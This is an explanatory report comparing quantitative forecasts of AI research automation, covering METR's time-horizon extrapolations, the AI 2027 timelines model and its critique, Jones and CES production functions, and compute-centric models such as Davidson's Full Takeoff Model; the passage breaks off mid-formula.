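# How quantitative models of AI research automation weight agent autonomy, compute and ideas

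## What these models predict and the quantities they share

Quantitative models of AI research automation forecast when AI will take over the work of improving AI, and how much faster AI will improve once it does. A typical model starts from a company's computing power, its research staff and the measured ability of its best AI, and uses a few equations to project future progress. Forecasters treat AI research separately from other jobs because a better AI can help build its successor, so progress may speed itself up. The published models share much of their arithmetic but disagree about the binding constraint, the input whose shortage limits progress so that adding more of the other inputs helps little.

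### The research loop

A company that develops AI repeats a cycle. A researcher proposes a change, such as a new way of filtering the training data, and someone writes the code for it. The team tests the change on small models, using chips that other teams also want. After reading the results, researchers drop most of the ideas, and the company uses the few that remain in its next large training run. The resulting model then helps propose and code the next round of changes.

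AI can contribute to this loop at more than one point. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, separates coding from research taste. Automating coding lets a project implement experiments faster. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from results, so a project with better taste gets more out of each experiment.

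Other parts of the loop are harder to speed up by adding workers, whether human or AI. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the research group Forethought notes that a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and that training each new generation of AI could take months. It finds plausible ways around both limits, since better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs. Still, when the AI Futures Project began simulating the training run explicitly in August 2026, its forecast of progress after the automation of coding slowed somewhat.

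### Dates and speedups

Some models predict when AI will reach a milestone. The AI Futures Project uses two milestones that recur throughout this literature. An AI counts as an Automated Coder if the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The higher milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI.

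Both definitions can be met while people are still useful, because each compares an all-AI team with an all-human one. A company could reach the Automated Coder milestone while its engineers still caught mistakes that the AI missed. The AI Futures Project's original specification also limited compute use, to 5% of the company's compute for running the automated coders and 1% for the automated researcher's work.

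The models don't all predict the same milestone. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 research note by Thomas Kwa for METR, which evaluates AI systems, gives a median of mid-2032 for the automation of 99% of AI research and development. Lifland and colleagues, writing nine months later, think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. The newer forecast concerns a different milestone and draws on evidence that AI was already speeding up work at Anthropic, so disagreement about scarce inputs can explain only part of the five-year gap.

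Other models estimate a speedup without predicting dates. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also from Forethought, Davidson and Houlden start from the point when AI can fully automate AI research. They estimate that software would then improve 2 to 32 times as fast as it did in 2020–2024, with a median of 8, and ask whether the pace would rise or fall after that. The AI Futures Model produces both dates and speedups. In its simulations, the transition from a Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence sometimes takes months and sometimes stalls until the company gets more compute.

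Speedups come in two units that are easy to confuse. Labour uplift is how many times faster people would have to work without AI to get as much done as they do with it, and coding uplift is the same measure for coding alone. The pace of progress is how fast capabilities improve relative to a past rate. It rises by less than labour uplift because labour is only one input to progress, so Lifland and colleagues regard a 1.7-fold pace as a much bigger deal than employees who are 1.7 times as productive.

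### Training compute, software efficiency and effective compute

Training compute is used to train the main AI model, and experiment compute is used by researchers to test ideas. Experiment compute can be far larger. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on final training runs for the models it released. The rest paid for scaling experiments, synthetic data and basic research. This estimate covers one company in one year, but on these figures a quantitative model that included only final training runs would leave out about nine-tenths of the spending.

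*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) splits the inputs further and adds inference compute, which runs the AI systems that do research. It treats inference compute, training compute, experiment compute, human labour and data as separate possible bottlenecks. Most of the forecasting models divide the inputs less finely, and often a single quantity C covers more than one use of compute.

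Software efficiency, written S, is the capability developers get from each unit of training compute, relative to a base year. If S rises from 1 to 5, a developer can match the base-year model with a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts better data and training techniques, as well as better algorithms, as sources of these gains.

Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by software efficiency. Kwa assumes that in early 2026 compute grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency grows fivefold. At those rates, a company that trains its base-year model with 100 units of computation would train with 260 units a year later, each worth five of the old ones, so effective compute would be 260 × 5 = 1,300. A developer still using base-year methods would need 13 times the original computation to match the new model. The logarithms of the two growth factors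 add up to the logarithm of growth in effective compute, and software contributes about 63% of that total.

Many models use effective compute as their measure of capability, but nobody can observe it directly. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a forecaster needs some test of capability to say that two AI systems are equally capable. In August 2026 the group's website began showing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, instead of effective compute. The group assumes that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of ECI points.

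The software factor in the product is also the less certain one. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by close to a factor of ten. Much of the measured gain may come from better data, or from a few changes that help more at larger scale, rather than from a steady supply of new algorithms. If so, a forecaster who attributes the past growth of S to research ideas may be crediting researchers with gains that came from growing compute.

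In this report, "effective compute" always means training compute multiplied by software efficiency. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the term differently, for the research work that a stock of chips supplies at the current level of efficiency, which is a measure of the size of the AI workforce.

### The research production function

The models need a rule that turns research effort into better software. Kwa's note uses a common one, which economists call a Jones model after Charles Jones's work on economic growth:

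S′ = L^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

S′ is the rate at which software efficiency rises, L is research labour and C is compute. The exponent α gives the returns to labour. If α were 0.5, four times the labour would double the rate of improvement. The exponent ζ gives the returns to compute. The last exponent contains β, the difficulty exponent, which sets how fast improvement gets harder as software efficiency rises.

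Dividing both sides by S gives the proportional growth rate of software efficiency, L^α · C^ζ · S^(−β). If β were zero, constant labour and compute would produce steady exponential growth, but when β is above zero, growth slows unless labour or compute keeps rising. METR's note puts β between 0.3 and 1. At 0.3, a tenfold gain in software efficiency halves the growth rate that the same labour and compute can produce, and at 1 it cuts that rate to a tenth.

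Kwa gives labour a fairly small role. He assumes that α and ζ add up to between 0.8 and 1, and that labour's share of the sum is between 0.12 and 0.35. At the midpoints of these ranges, α is about 0.21 and ζ about 0.69, so doubling labour raises research output by 16% and doubling compute raises it by 61%. He calls the parameters educated guesses, drawn from other models and from asking around.

Each candidate constraint appears in this formula. Autonomy, the ability of AI agents to work alone for long stretches, enters through L. In Kwa's version, AI takes over a fraction f of the research tasks and people move to the rest, so effective labour becomes L/(1−f). Automating half the tasks doubles effective labour, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The fraction f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. This creates a feedback loop in which better software automates more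 tasks and so increases the effective labour available to improve the software.

Compute, C, is an input to experiments inside the formula. It also multiplies S outside the formula to give effective compute, so growth in the supply of chips raises capability even in a year when researchers discover nothing.

Ideas enter through β, since a high β means that the next improvement takes much more effort than the last. They also matter through research taste, which Kwa deliberately leaves out of the formula. Taste would multiply the whole right-hand side, because a team that picks better experiments learns more from the same staff and chips. Kwa warns that progress after full automation could be faster than his model predicts if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient.

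Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asks how much labour uplift it would take for AI to double the overall pace of progress. Software is only one factor in effective compute, so it must improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast (Kwa's growth rates give 2.6). She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, α is one half and the required uplift is the square of the software acceleration, or roughly 4 to 9 times. Several months of faster progress have also used up easy improvements more quickly, an effect represented by β, so she settles on perhaps 10 times.

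With Kwa's middle value for α, a 2.6-fold acceleration of software would take about 90 times the labour. Much of the apparent conflict with Cotra's figure comes from units. Kwa counts workers in parallel, while Cotra counts speed, as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day outside. She notes that a team of ten does not do ten times the valuable work of one person, so the two kinds of labour multiplier can't be compared directly. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project observes that in his group's model the speed equivalent of coding labour is roughly the square root of the parallel amount. By that rule, 90 times the workers is equivalent to between 9 and 10 times the speed, which is close to Cotra's figure.

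### How far one input can replace another

The product L^α · C^ζ has the Cobb-Douglas form, in which each doubling of one input raises the product by the same factor, however unbalanced the inputs become. No input in a Cobb-Douglas model sets an absolute limit, so a company with a fixed number of chips could reach any speed by adding enough labour.

The alternative is CES, short for constant elasticity of substitution. For research output X it reads

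X = (a · C^ρ + (1−a) · L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where a is the weight on compute and ρ, the substitution parameter, says how easily one input replaces the other. As ρ approaches zero the formula turns into Cobb-Douglas. Below zero the scarcer input limits output, more strictly the lower ρ is, and with compute fixed there is a ceiling that no amount of labour can pass. Economists often quote the elasticity σ instead, which equals 1/(1−ρ).

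The table works this out for two inputs of equal weight, both starting at 1, when one grows and the other stays put.

| ρ | σ | Output with 10 times one input | Output with 100 times one input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 2.9 | 6.8 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| −2 | 0.33 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Two of these values come from the AI Futures Model. Its median ρ between labour and compute is about −0.15, and its ρ between coding tasks is about −2. The second value means that one kind of work is a poor substitute for another, so ten times as much debugging does little for a project that lacks people to design its experiments. METR's simpler model sets ρ between labour and compute at zero and allows no substitution between tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also makes tasks complements, with σ between zero and one.

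Kwa reports asking Eli Lifland why the AI Futures Model did not simply use Cobb-Douglas for labour and compute, given that its plausible range for ρ includes zero. Lifland objected that Cobb-Douglas gives infinite progress from infinite compute with no extra labour. Kwa finds this less absurd than it sounds, and adds that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the years he models. For a change of that size, the first two rows of the table support him, since their values of 10 and 6.8 are fairly close. A much lower ρ between labour and compute would make a bigger difference. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimate that labour and compute are strong substitutes under one specification and that σ is near zero under another, so almost the whole range of substitutability remains possible.

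### Three families of model

In one family of models, forecasters extrapolate a measure of autonomy, or what AI agents can do unaided, and guess what level amounts to automated research. The main measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate.

A second family of models estimates how much effective compute an AI would need to do the work, then forecasts when training runs will reach that amount. The AI Futures Project traces this approach from early comparisons with the human brain, through Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, to Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE. In the last two, partial automation can also bring the date forward.

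The ideas family consists of growth models such as Forethought's, which hold compute fixed and weigh the feedback from automated research against the rising difficulty of discovery. In these models, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles, and progress accelerates on its own if r exceeds 1. Some models, such as the AI Futures Model, combine parts of all three approaches.

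In all of these models, AI can make research labour far more plentiful than it is now. They differ on whether a company would next run short of agents that can handle the remaining tasks without help, chips to run experiments on, or ideas worth testing on those chips.

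## Forecasts that extrapolate the length of tasks agents can complete

The argument that autonomy is the binding constraint rests on research being a long chain of tasks. Suppose an agent can reliably do coding tasks that take a person an hour. An engineer must then cut each project into hour-long pieces, describe every piece, check the result and decide what comes next. One engineer can keep up with only a few such agents, so buying chips to run more of them mostly adds to the work waiting for the engineer. If the agent can do tasks that take a person a month, the engineer has far fewer handovers and can supervise many more agents. An agent that can do the longest tasks in the chain can work without the engineer, so the company can add research labour by running more copies.

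According to the AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, people usually do better on a hard task if they spend more time on it, but an AI's score levels off when the task is too long for it. If that still holds, a company can't get its agents to finish longer tasks just by running them for longer, so the length of task they can finish is the number to forecast. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the same group calling METR's measure of this length "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

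### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by timing how long people take to complete tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. A computer can check whether an attempt succeeded, and the task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Where METR lacks reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester needed.

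METR then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, which gives the probability of success as a function of the logarithm of task length. One way to write the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the length of the task in human time, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has an even chance. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve crosses 80%, and it is much shorter. For OpenAI's GPT-5, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed METR's figures of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

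In METR's original data, the 80% horizon was about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a k of about 0.86. On that curve, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have a 99% horizon of about eight minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, so the eight-minute figure is only an extrapolation. Still, the case for autonomy depends on agents completing long tasks reliably, and a 50% success rate falls far short of that.

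A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can run by itself. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's contractors start each task without background, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire, not by someone who knows the project. The tasks are also tidier than most real work. An agent's failures are partly consistent. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Running the agent again doesn't help with the tasks it always fails, so a person has to take over.

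### The trend so far

In March 2025, METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, had a 50% horizon of about an hour. METR (2026) then enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228, and its estimates of the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023 and from 109 days to 89 for the period since 2024. Part of this change came from the choice of tasks. On the new set, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which steepened the trend.

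Agents soon became too capable for the new task set to measure reliably, also. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on five of those. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

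Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced new, harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. Cotra had guessed in January that the figure for the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, but by March she thought this much too conservative. The November result, though measured on different tasks, was close to her first guess. This suggests caution about inferring a change of trend from one or two new models.

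Models did worse on tasks that METR couldn't score automatically. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment and colleagues do find improvement on hard-to-score tasks, but the 27-hour figure applies to work with checkable answers, which doesn't include choosing a research direction.

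### Reading dates off the trend

If the horizon is H₀ now and doubles every T months, it reaches a threshold H after T · log₂(H/H₀) months. Going from 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is 9.5 months from 20 November 2026, which gives September 2027. The table uses the same formula and start date for longer thresholds. For the 80% horizon, the starting value is 5.4 hours, a fifth of 27.

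| Threshold | Doublings from 27 hours | 50% horizon, doubling every 3.6 months | 80% horizon, doubling every 3.6 months | 50% horizon, doubling every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | September 2027 | May 2028 | June 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | October 2028 | June 2029 | July 2030 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 7.8 | March 2029 | December 2029 | June 2031 |

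Forecasters often use the 80% horizon instead of the 50% horizon because a company would hesitate to hand its research to agents that fail half the time. This makes every forecast date about eight months later.

An error in the current horizon has a fairly small effect on these forecasts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and found that a systematic error in them could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, a bias that might change the doubling time.

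The larger risk is that the doubling time changes. The post *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR's January update, argues that the fast trend will probably slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributes that trend to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks with a clear measure of success. A company could expand reinforcement learning quickly while it was a small part of the computing budget, but once it takes up a sizable share, it can't keep growing much faster than the budget. METR's 3.6-month doubling time still amounts to tenfold growth a year, the rate that the post expected to fade, so the slowdown hasn't shown up yet. If the argument is right, growth in autonomy depends on growth in compute, so an extrapolation of task length is partly a forecast of compute growth.

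Nobody has established which threshold amounts to automated research, either. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares benchmark horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. The exact ratios are doubtful because Naam inferred the benchmark figures from ECI scores, not METR's tests. A constant 33-fold gap would delay each date in the table by five doublings, which is about 18 months if horizons double every 3.6 months and about 35 months if they double every seven. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, which would mean that horizons double more slowly on real work than on benchmarks and that the dates could be off by much more. Doubts like these are one reason some forecasters use coding uplift or revenue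 instead.

### The AI 2027 timelines forecast

The best-known extrapolation of this kind, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), supported the *AI 2027* scenario. It predicted when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task in AI research. To meet the definition, the company must be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer. The AI doesn't need to be able to decide which experiments to run.

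Their "time horizon extension" model starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025. Each forecaster then estimated the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of work, and Lifland's was 10 years. Lifland thought a six-month horizon would be enough if it were measured on real work against the best people's times, but that this corresponded to about 10 years on tasks like METR's with METR's way of timing people. His 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years, which is about five years of progress at the model's median doubling time of 4.5 months. That doubling time was a compromise between METR's long-run trend of seven months and faster recent trends.

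If the length of tasks agents can complete grows exponentially, every doubling takes 4.5 months. If it grows superexponentially, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the second takes about 4.1 months and the third about 3.6. Lifland gave exponential growth a 45% chance, superexponential growth 45% and growth that slows down 10%. Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%, respectively.

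The choice of shape makes a big difference to how long the wait is from March 2025, even before any speedup from AI:

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Exponential | Superexponential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's threshold is about 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. Reaching it takes 28 months longer if task length grows exponentially, but less than eight months longer if growth is superexponential. A forecaster who is confident in superexponential growth therefore has little need to know how much autonomy is required for research.

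Lifland and Jurkovic then added about four months for the agents to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies' internal models are better than the public ones METR tests. Finally, they accounted for AI speeding up research. Lifland expected a superhuman coder to make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic 5.5 times. In the simulation, the multiplier rises towards that value as AI approaches the threshold. They assumed that algorithms supplied half of AI progress and compute the other half, so overall progress speeds up by less than algorithmic progress does.

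With this feedback and median parameters, the model's forecast for a superhuman coder was January 2027 under superexponential growth and September 2028 under exponential growth. Both dates are earlier than the waits in the table imply, whichever forecaster's threshold is used. Lifland's full simulation, which drew every parameter from its range, gave a median of August 2027.

Lifland put more weight on a companion method called "benchmarks and gaps". It started by fitting a curve to AI scores on RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of machine-learning research tasks. The curve reached roughly the level of the best human, given eight hours per task, sometime in 2026. The forecasters then estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, it would take to get from such an AI to a superhuman coder. Lifland's medians were 18 months for handling longer tasks, three for larger codebases, six for working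 without outside feedback, and about 16 for everything else, including cost and speed. Task length therefore made up less than half of the total. His median date from this method was December 2028.

*comments on ai 2027* quotes a critic who objects that such forecasts have a poor record, because people keep discovering new gaps after AI has crossed the old ones. It replies that with earlier benchmarks, it was usually clearer that solving them would leave AI nowhere near a superhuman coder. That may be true, but the forecasters' estimate that AI would need six months to close the gap in working without feedback was largely intuition, and METR's results on hard-to-score tasks suggest that this gap was still open in late 2026.

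### The dispute over superexponential growth

In June 2025 a pseudonymous computational physicist, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, turned the verbal rule about shrinking doublings into an equation:

H(t) = H₀ · (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

Here T₀ is the first doubling time and α is the fraction by which each doubling time is shorter than the last, 0.1 in the forecast. The doubling times form a shrinking geometric series, so infinitely many fit into a finite period, T₀/α. With the median parameters, this period is 45 months, after which the formula no longer gives a meaningful result.

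This deadline doesn't depend on AI's initial time horizon or the horizon it needs to reach. An AI that starts with a horizon of a nanosecond and needs one of a trillion years still reaches it within the 45 months. When a Reddit user cut the initial horizon to 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation, the most likely arrival date was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035. According to the critique, the forecasters also should not have fixed α at 10% with no uncertainty, given how much the result depends on it.

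Lifland had already changed some of this in a May 2025 update, adding uncertainty to α and making superexponential growth unlikely at short horizons and more likely at long ones. He argued that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lower the probability of superexponential growth there. This addresses the nanosecond example but doesn't explain why growth should take this form.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* makes two main arguments that time horizons will grow faster than exponentially. The first is that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity with finite effective compute, so if such an AI is possible, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. The second is that each doubling of the horizon should get easier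 once an AI has learned the planning and error correction that long projects require. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may take new abilities, but a 2,000-year project requires much the same skills as a 1,000-year one.

The first argument seems right, but it doesn't establish when growth in horizons would become faster than exponential. Horizons could grow exponentially until they reach the threshold for a superhuman coder, and only then grow faster. In response to the second argument, titotal doubts that long tasks get easier for language models, because the models learn from examples and there are many more tutorials and worked examples for short tasks than for year-long ones.

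The measurements so far give little support to the superexponential curve. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity at a finite date. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time is an equal step in difficulty. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, and elsewhere it rises almost in line with the logarithm of human time. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

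If the skills argument is right, the flat stretch should be among long tasks, but Fithian found it among short ones. Leading models crossed it between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so some of the apparent acceleration in those years may be an artifact of measuring progress by task length. METR had too few long tasks to rule out another flat stretch at a month or a year.

Titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it matched neither past horizons nor plausible past speedups from AI. The AI Futures Project blamed this largely on a bug. Lifland and Jurkovic had intended the extra speed from AI (the multiplier minus one) to grow by a constant percentage, but their code applied the percentage to the whole multiplier. Halfway between multipliers of 1.1 and 8.5, the code gave 3.06 instead of 1.87. Fixing the bug moved the median forecast about nine months later. It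 also made the superexponential version match past horizons much better, but the exponential version matched them worse. The group admits that the good match was luck, since it hadn't tested the fit before publishing.

Later models offer a fairer but crude test. With the median parameters and no speedup from AI, the 80% horizon at the end of 2025 is about 70 minutes under superexponential growth and 65 under exponential growth, so results from that year could hardly distinguish the two. A commenter on tdo's post had called GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes, reported in August 2025, strong evidence against the superexponential curve, which the graph in *AI 2027* put at four hours for the end of the year. By November 2026 the superexponential curve had reached about 12 hours and the exponential about 5.4. METR's 50% horizon of 27 hours converts to about 5.4 hours at 80%. That favours the exponential,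 but the conversion is rough, the tasks are new, and any speedup from AI would push both curves up.

All the corrections together moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Although the forecast is built on autonomy, the largest single change came from an assumption about finding new ideas. In the May 2025 update, Lifland assumed that each doubling of total research effort brings the same amount of software progress, so that returns to effort diminish. This added 13 months, while the new treatment of superexponential growth added five. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model with one that put full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because it included less speedup from AI before that point.

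## Forecasts in which compute decides when research is automated

Forecasters who extrapolate time horizons assume that whatever has made agents better will keep growing at the same rate. Compute-based models forecast that growth directly, by predicting when the largest training run will have enough effective compute for AI to do a given share of human work. If this approach is right, a company without autonomous agents is missing them mainly because it lacks compute, and a big enough training run would give its AI the missing abilities.

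### The case for compute

Forecasts from compute go back to 1976, when the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the part of the human brain that handles vision had 1.6 million times the processing power of computer vision systems. That is about 21 doublings, so if computers doubled in power every two years, they would catch up in about 40 years. *GATE*, a paper from Epoch AI (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), describes the implied date of 2016 as remarkably accurate for the arrival of impressive computer vision.

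More recent research ties performance more closely to compute. Scaling laws are simple formulas that predict a language model's performance from its number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and the number of examples it is trained on. Those two numbers also largely determine how much compute training uses. In practice, progress came from deep learning, which uses a lot of compute, though Erdil and colleagues concede that someone might instead have found a clever algorithm that reached general intelligence with little.

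Compute, unlike research taste, also has a standard unit, the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one step of arithmetic on a chip. An Nvidia H100 costs about $30,000 and performs around 10^15 FLOP per second, or roughly 10^18 FLOP a year for each dollar of its price. A forecaster can combine this figure with trends in chip design and spending, and with the time it takes to bring a new chip factory into production, usually about two years.

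However, this record doesn't prove that compute was the binding constraint. Effective compute includes software efficiency, which researchers have to improve, so capability would also have risen with effective compute if good ideas had been the scarcer input.

### From brain comparisons to biological anchors

Moravec later used the same reasoning to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in every area, would arrive. According to the AI Futures Project, he predicted in 1988 that it would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. The group considers these forecasts surprisingly good compared with what the forecasters' contemporaries would probably have predicted.

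Moravec's record is mixed, since his first date was wrong and his second was 30 years later. The other two forecasters' dates look much better now that Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Still, people remember all three forecasters partly because their predictions aged well.

These early forecasts compared a computer's speed with the brain's. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors instead estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI with human-level abilities. One anchor is the computation a person's brain performs while learning over the first 30 years of life, about 10^24 FLOP. Another is the far larger amount of computation that went into evolving the brain.

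Much of the range in between depends on how long a model must work on each training example. If it needs a month of thought per example instead of ten seconds, the training run needs about five orders of magnitude (100,000 times) more compute. This "horizon length" is a property of the training data and differs from METR's time horizon. Cotra also counted expected improvements in algorithms as additional training compute, so she forecast effective compute instead of chips alone. Her median date was 2050.

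### The Full Takeoff Model

Cotra's report treated AI as having little effect on the economy or on research until it crossed the final threshold. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, kept her estimates of the compute required and added the effects of AI that can do only part of the work. His Full Takeoff Model predicts when AI could automate all cognitive tasks, and how many years earlier it could automate 20% of them. He calls that interval "takeoff".

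Davidson weights tasks by their economic value in 2020, and counts any part of a job that relies on the brain or that someone could do remotely. To reach either threshold, AI must be good enough that companies could profitably adopt it within a year if they made this a priority, and enough chips must exist to run the copies that would replace people. He admits that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point. AI at the 20% level could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output.

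His default requirement for all cognitive tasks is 10^36 FLOP using the algorithms of 2020. For 20% of tasks it is 10^32, so the gap is four orders of magnitude. His evidence for this number is weak, as he acknowledges:

- GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's. Davidson guessed that AI might need two more improvements of that size to get from 20% to 100%, which gives a gap of about five orders of magnitude.
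- In people, a brain 10% larger goes with about five more IQ points. Extrapolating this to a brain ten times as large gives about 120 points, which he thought was enough to cross the gap. If a model ten times as large needs 100 times the training compute, the gap is two orders of magnitude.
- If the hardest tasks require training on month-long examples and the easier ones don't, the gap is more than five.
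- If it is awkward to hand AI only part of a job, companies won't automate much until AI can do nearly all of it, so the gap is smaller.

He settled on four, and regarded anything from one to eight as plausible.

The next step is to predict how fast the largest training run grows. Its effective compute is a product of three factors:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

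Davidson expects all three factors to rise faster once investors and governments "wake up" to AI's economic potential. The table gives his main default values.

| Quantity | Default in the Full Takeoff Model |
| --- | --- |
| Effective compute to automate 100% of cognitive tasks | 10^36 FLOP |
| Effective compute to automate 20% | 10^32 FLOP |
| Point of "wake-up" | AI could automate 6% of tasks |
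| World spending on AI compute after wake-up | Doubles every 3 years |
| Largest run's share of the world's AI compute after wake-up | Triples every year, up to a cap |
| Growth of inputs to hardware research | 4% a year before wake-up, 17% after |
| Growth of inputs to software research | 20% a year before wake-up, 25% after |
| Returns to hardware research | 5 doublings of FLOP per dollar for each doubling of cumulative research |
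| Returns to software research (r) | 1.25 doublings of software efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research |
| ρ between tasks | −0.5 |

Davidson based the spending figures on precedents such as growth in semiconductor sales, wartime munitions production, and American defence and space research after the Second World War. The returns come from growth models in which each improvement makes the next one harder. Extra money for hardware research is slow to have much effect because progress depends on cumulative spending. If growth in annual spending jumps from 5% to 17%, cumulative spending takes about eight years to reach even 10% growth.

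### How a wider gap slows takeoff

Suppose first that AI gives researchers no help. After wake-up, the largest run grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, then by about 0.4 once its share of the world's compute stops rising. Davidson's shortcut is to let the rising share cover one order of magnitude and divide the rest of the gap by 0.4:

years of takeoff ≈ (gap − 1) / 0.4

For the default gap of four, this gives 7.5 years, which Davidson rounds to eight. A gap of two takes 2.5 years and a gap of six takes 12.5. Doubling the gap from two to four triples the length of takeoff because a company can cross much of a small gap just by using a larger share of existing chips.

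The full model then lets AI do some of the work. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out separate production functions for goods and services, hardware research and software research. At each step, the model uses the size of the largest training run to determine what share of tasks AI can do. AI takes over those tasks and people move to the others. The extra research improves chips and software, and the extra output pays for more computing. The next training run is therefore larger, and AI can do more tasks.

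If AI automates a share x of the tasks, the amount of research work done each year rises by a factor between these two limits:

1/(1−x) and 1/(1−x)^(1−1/ρ)

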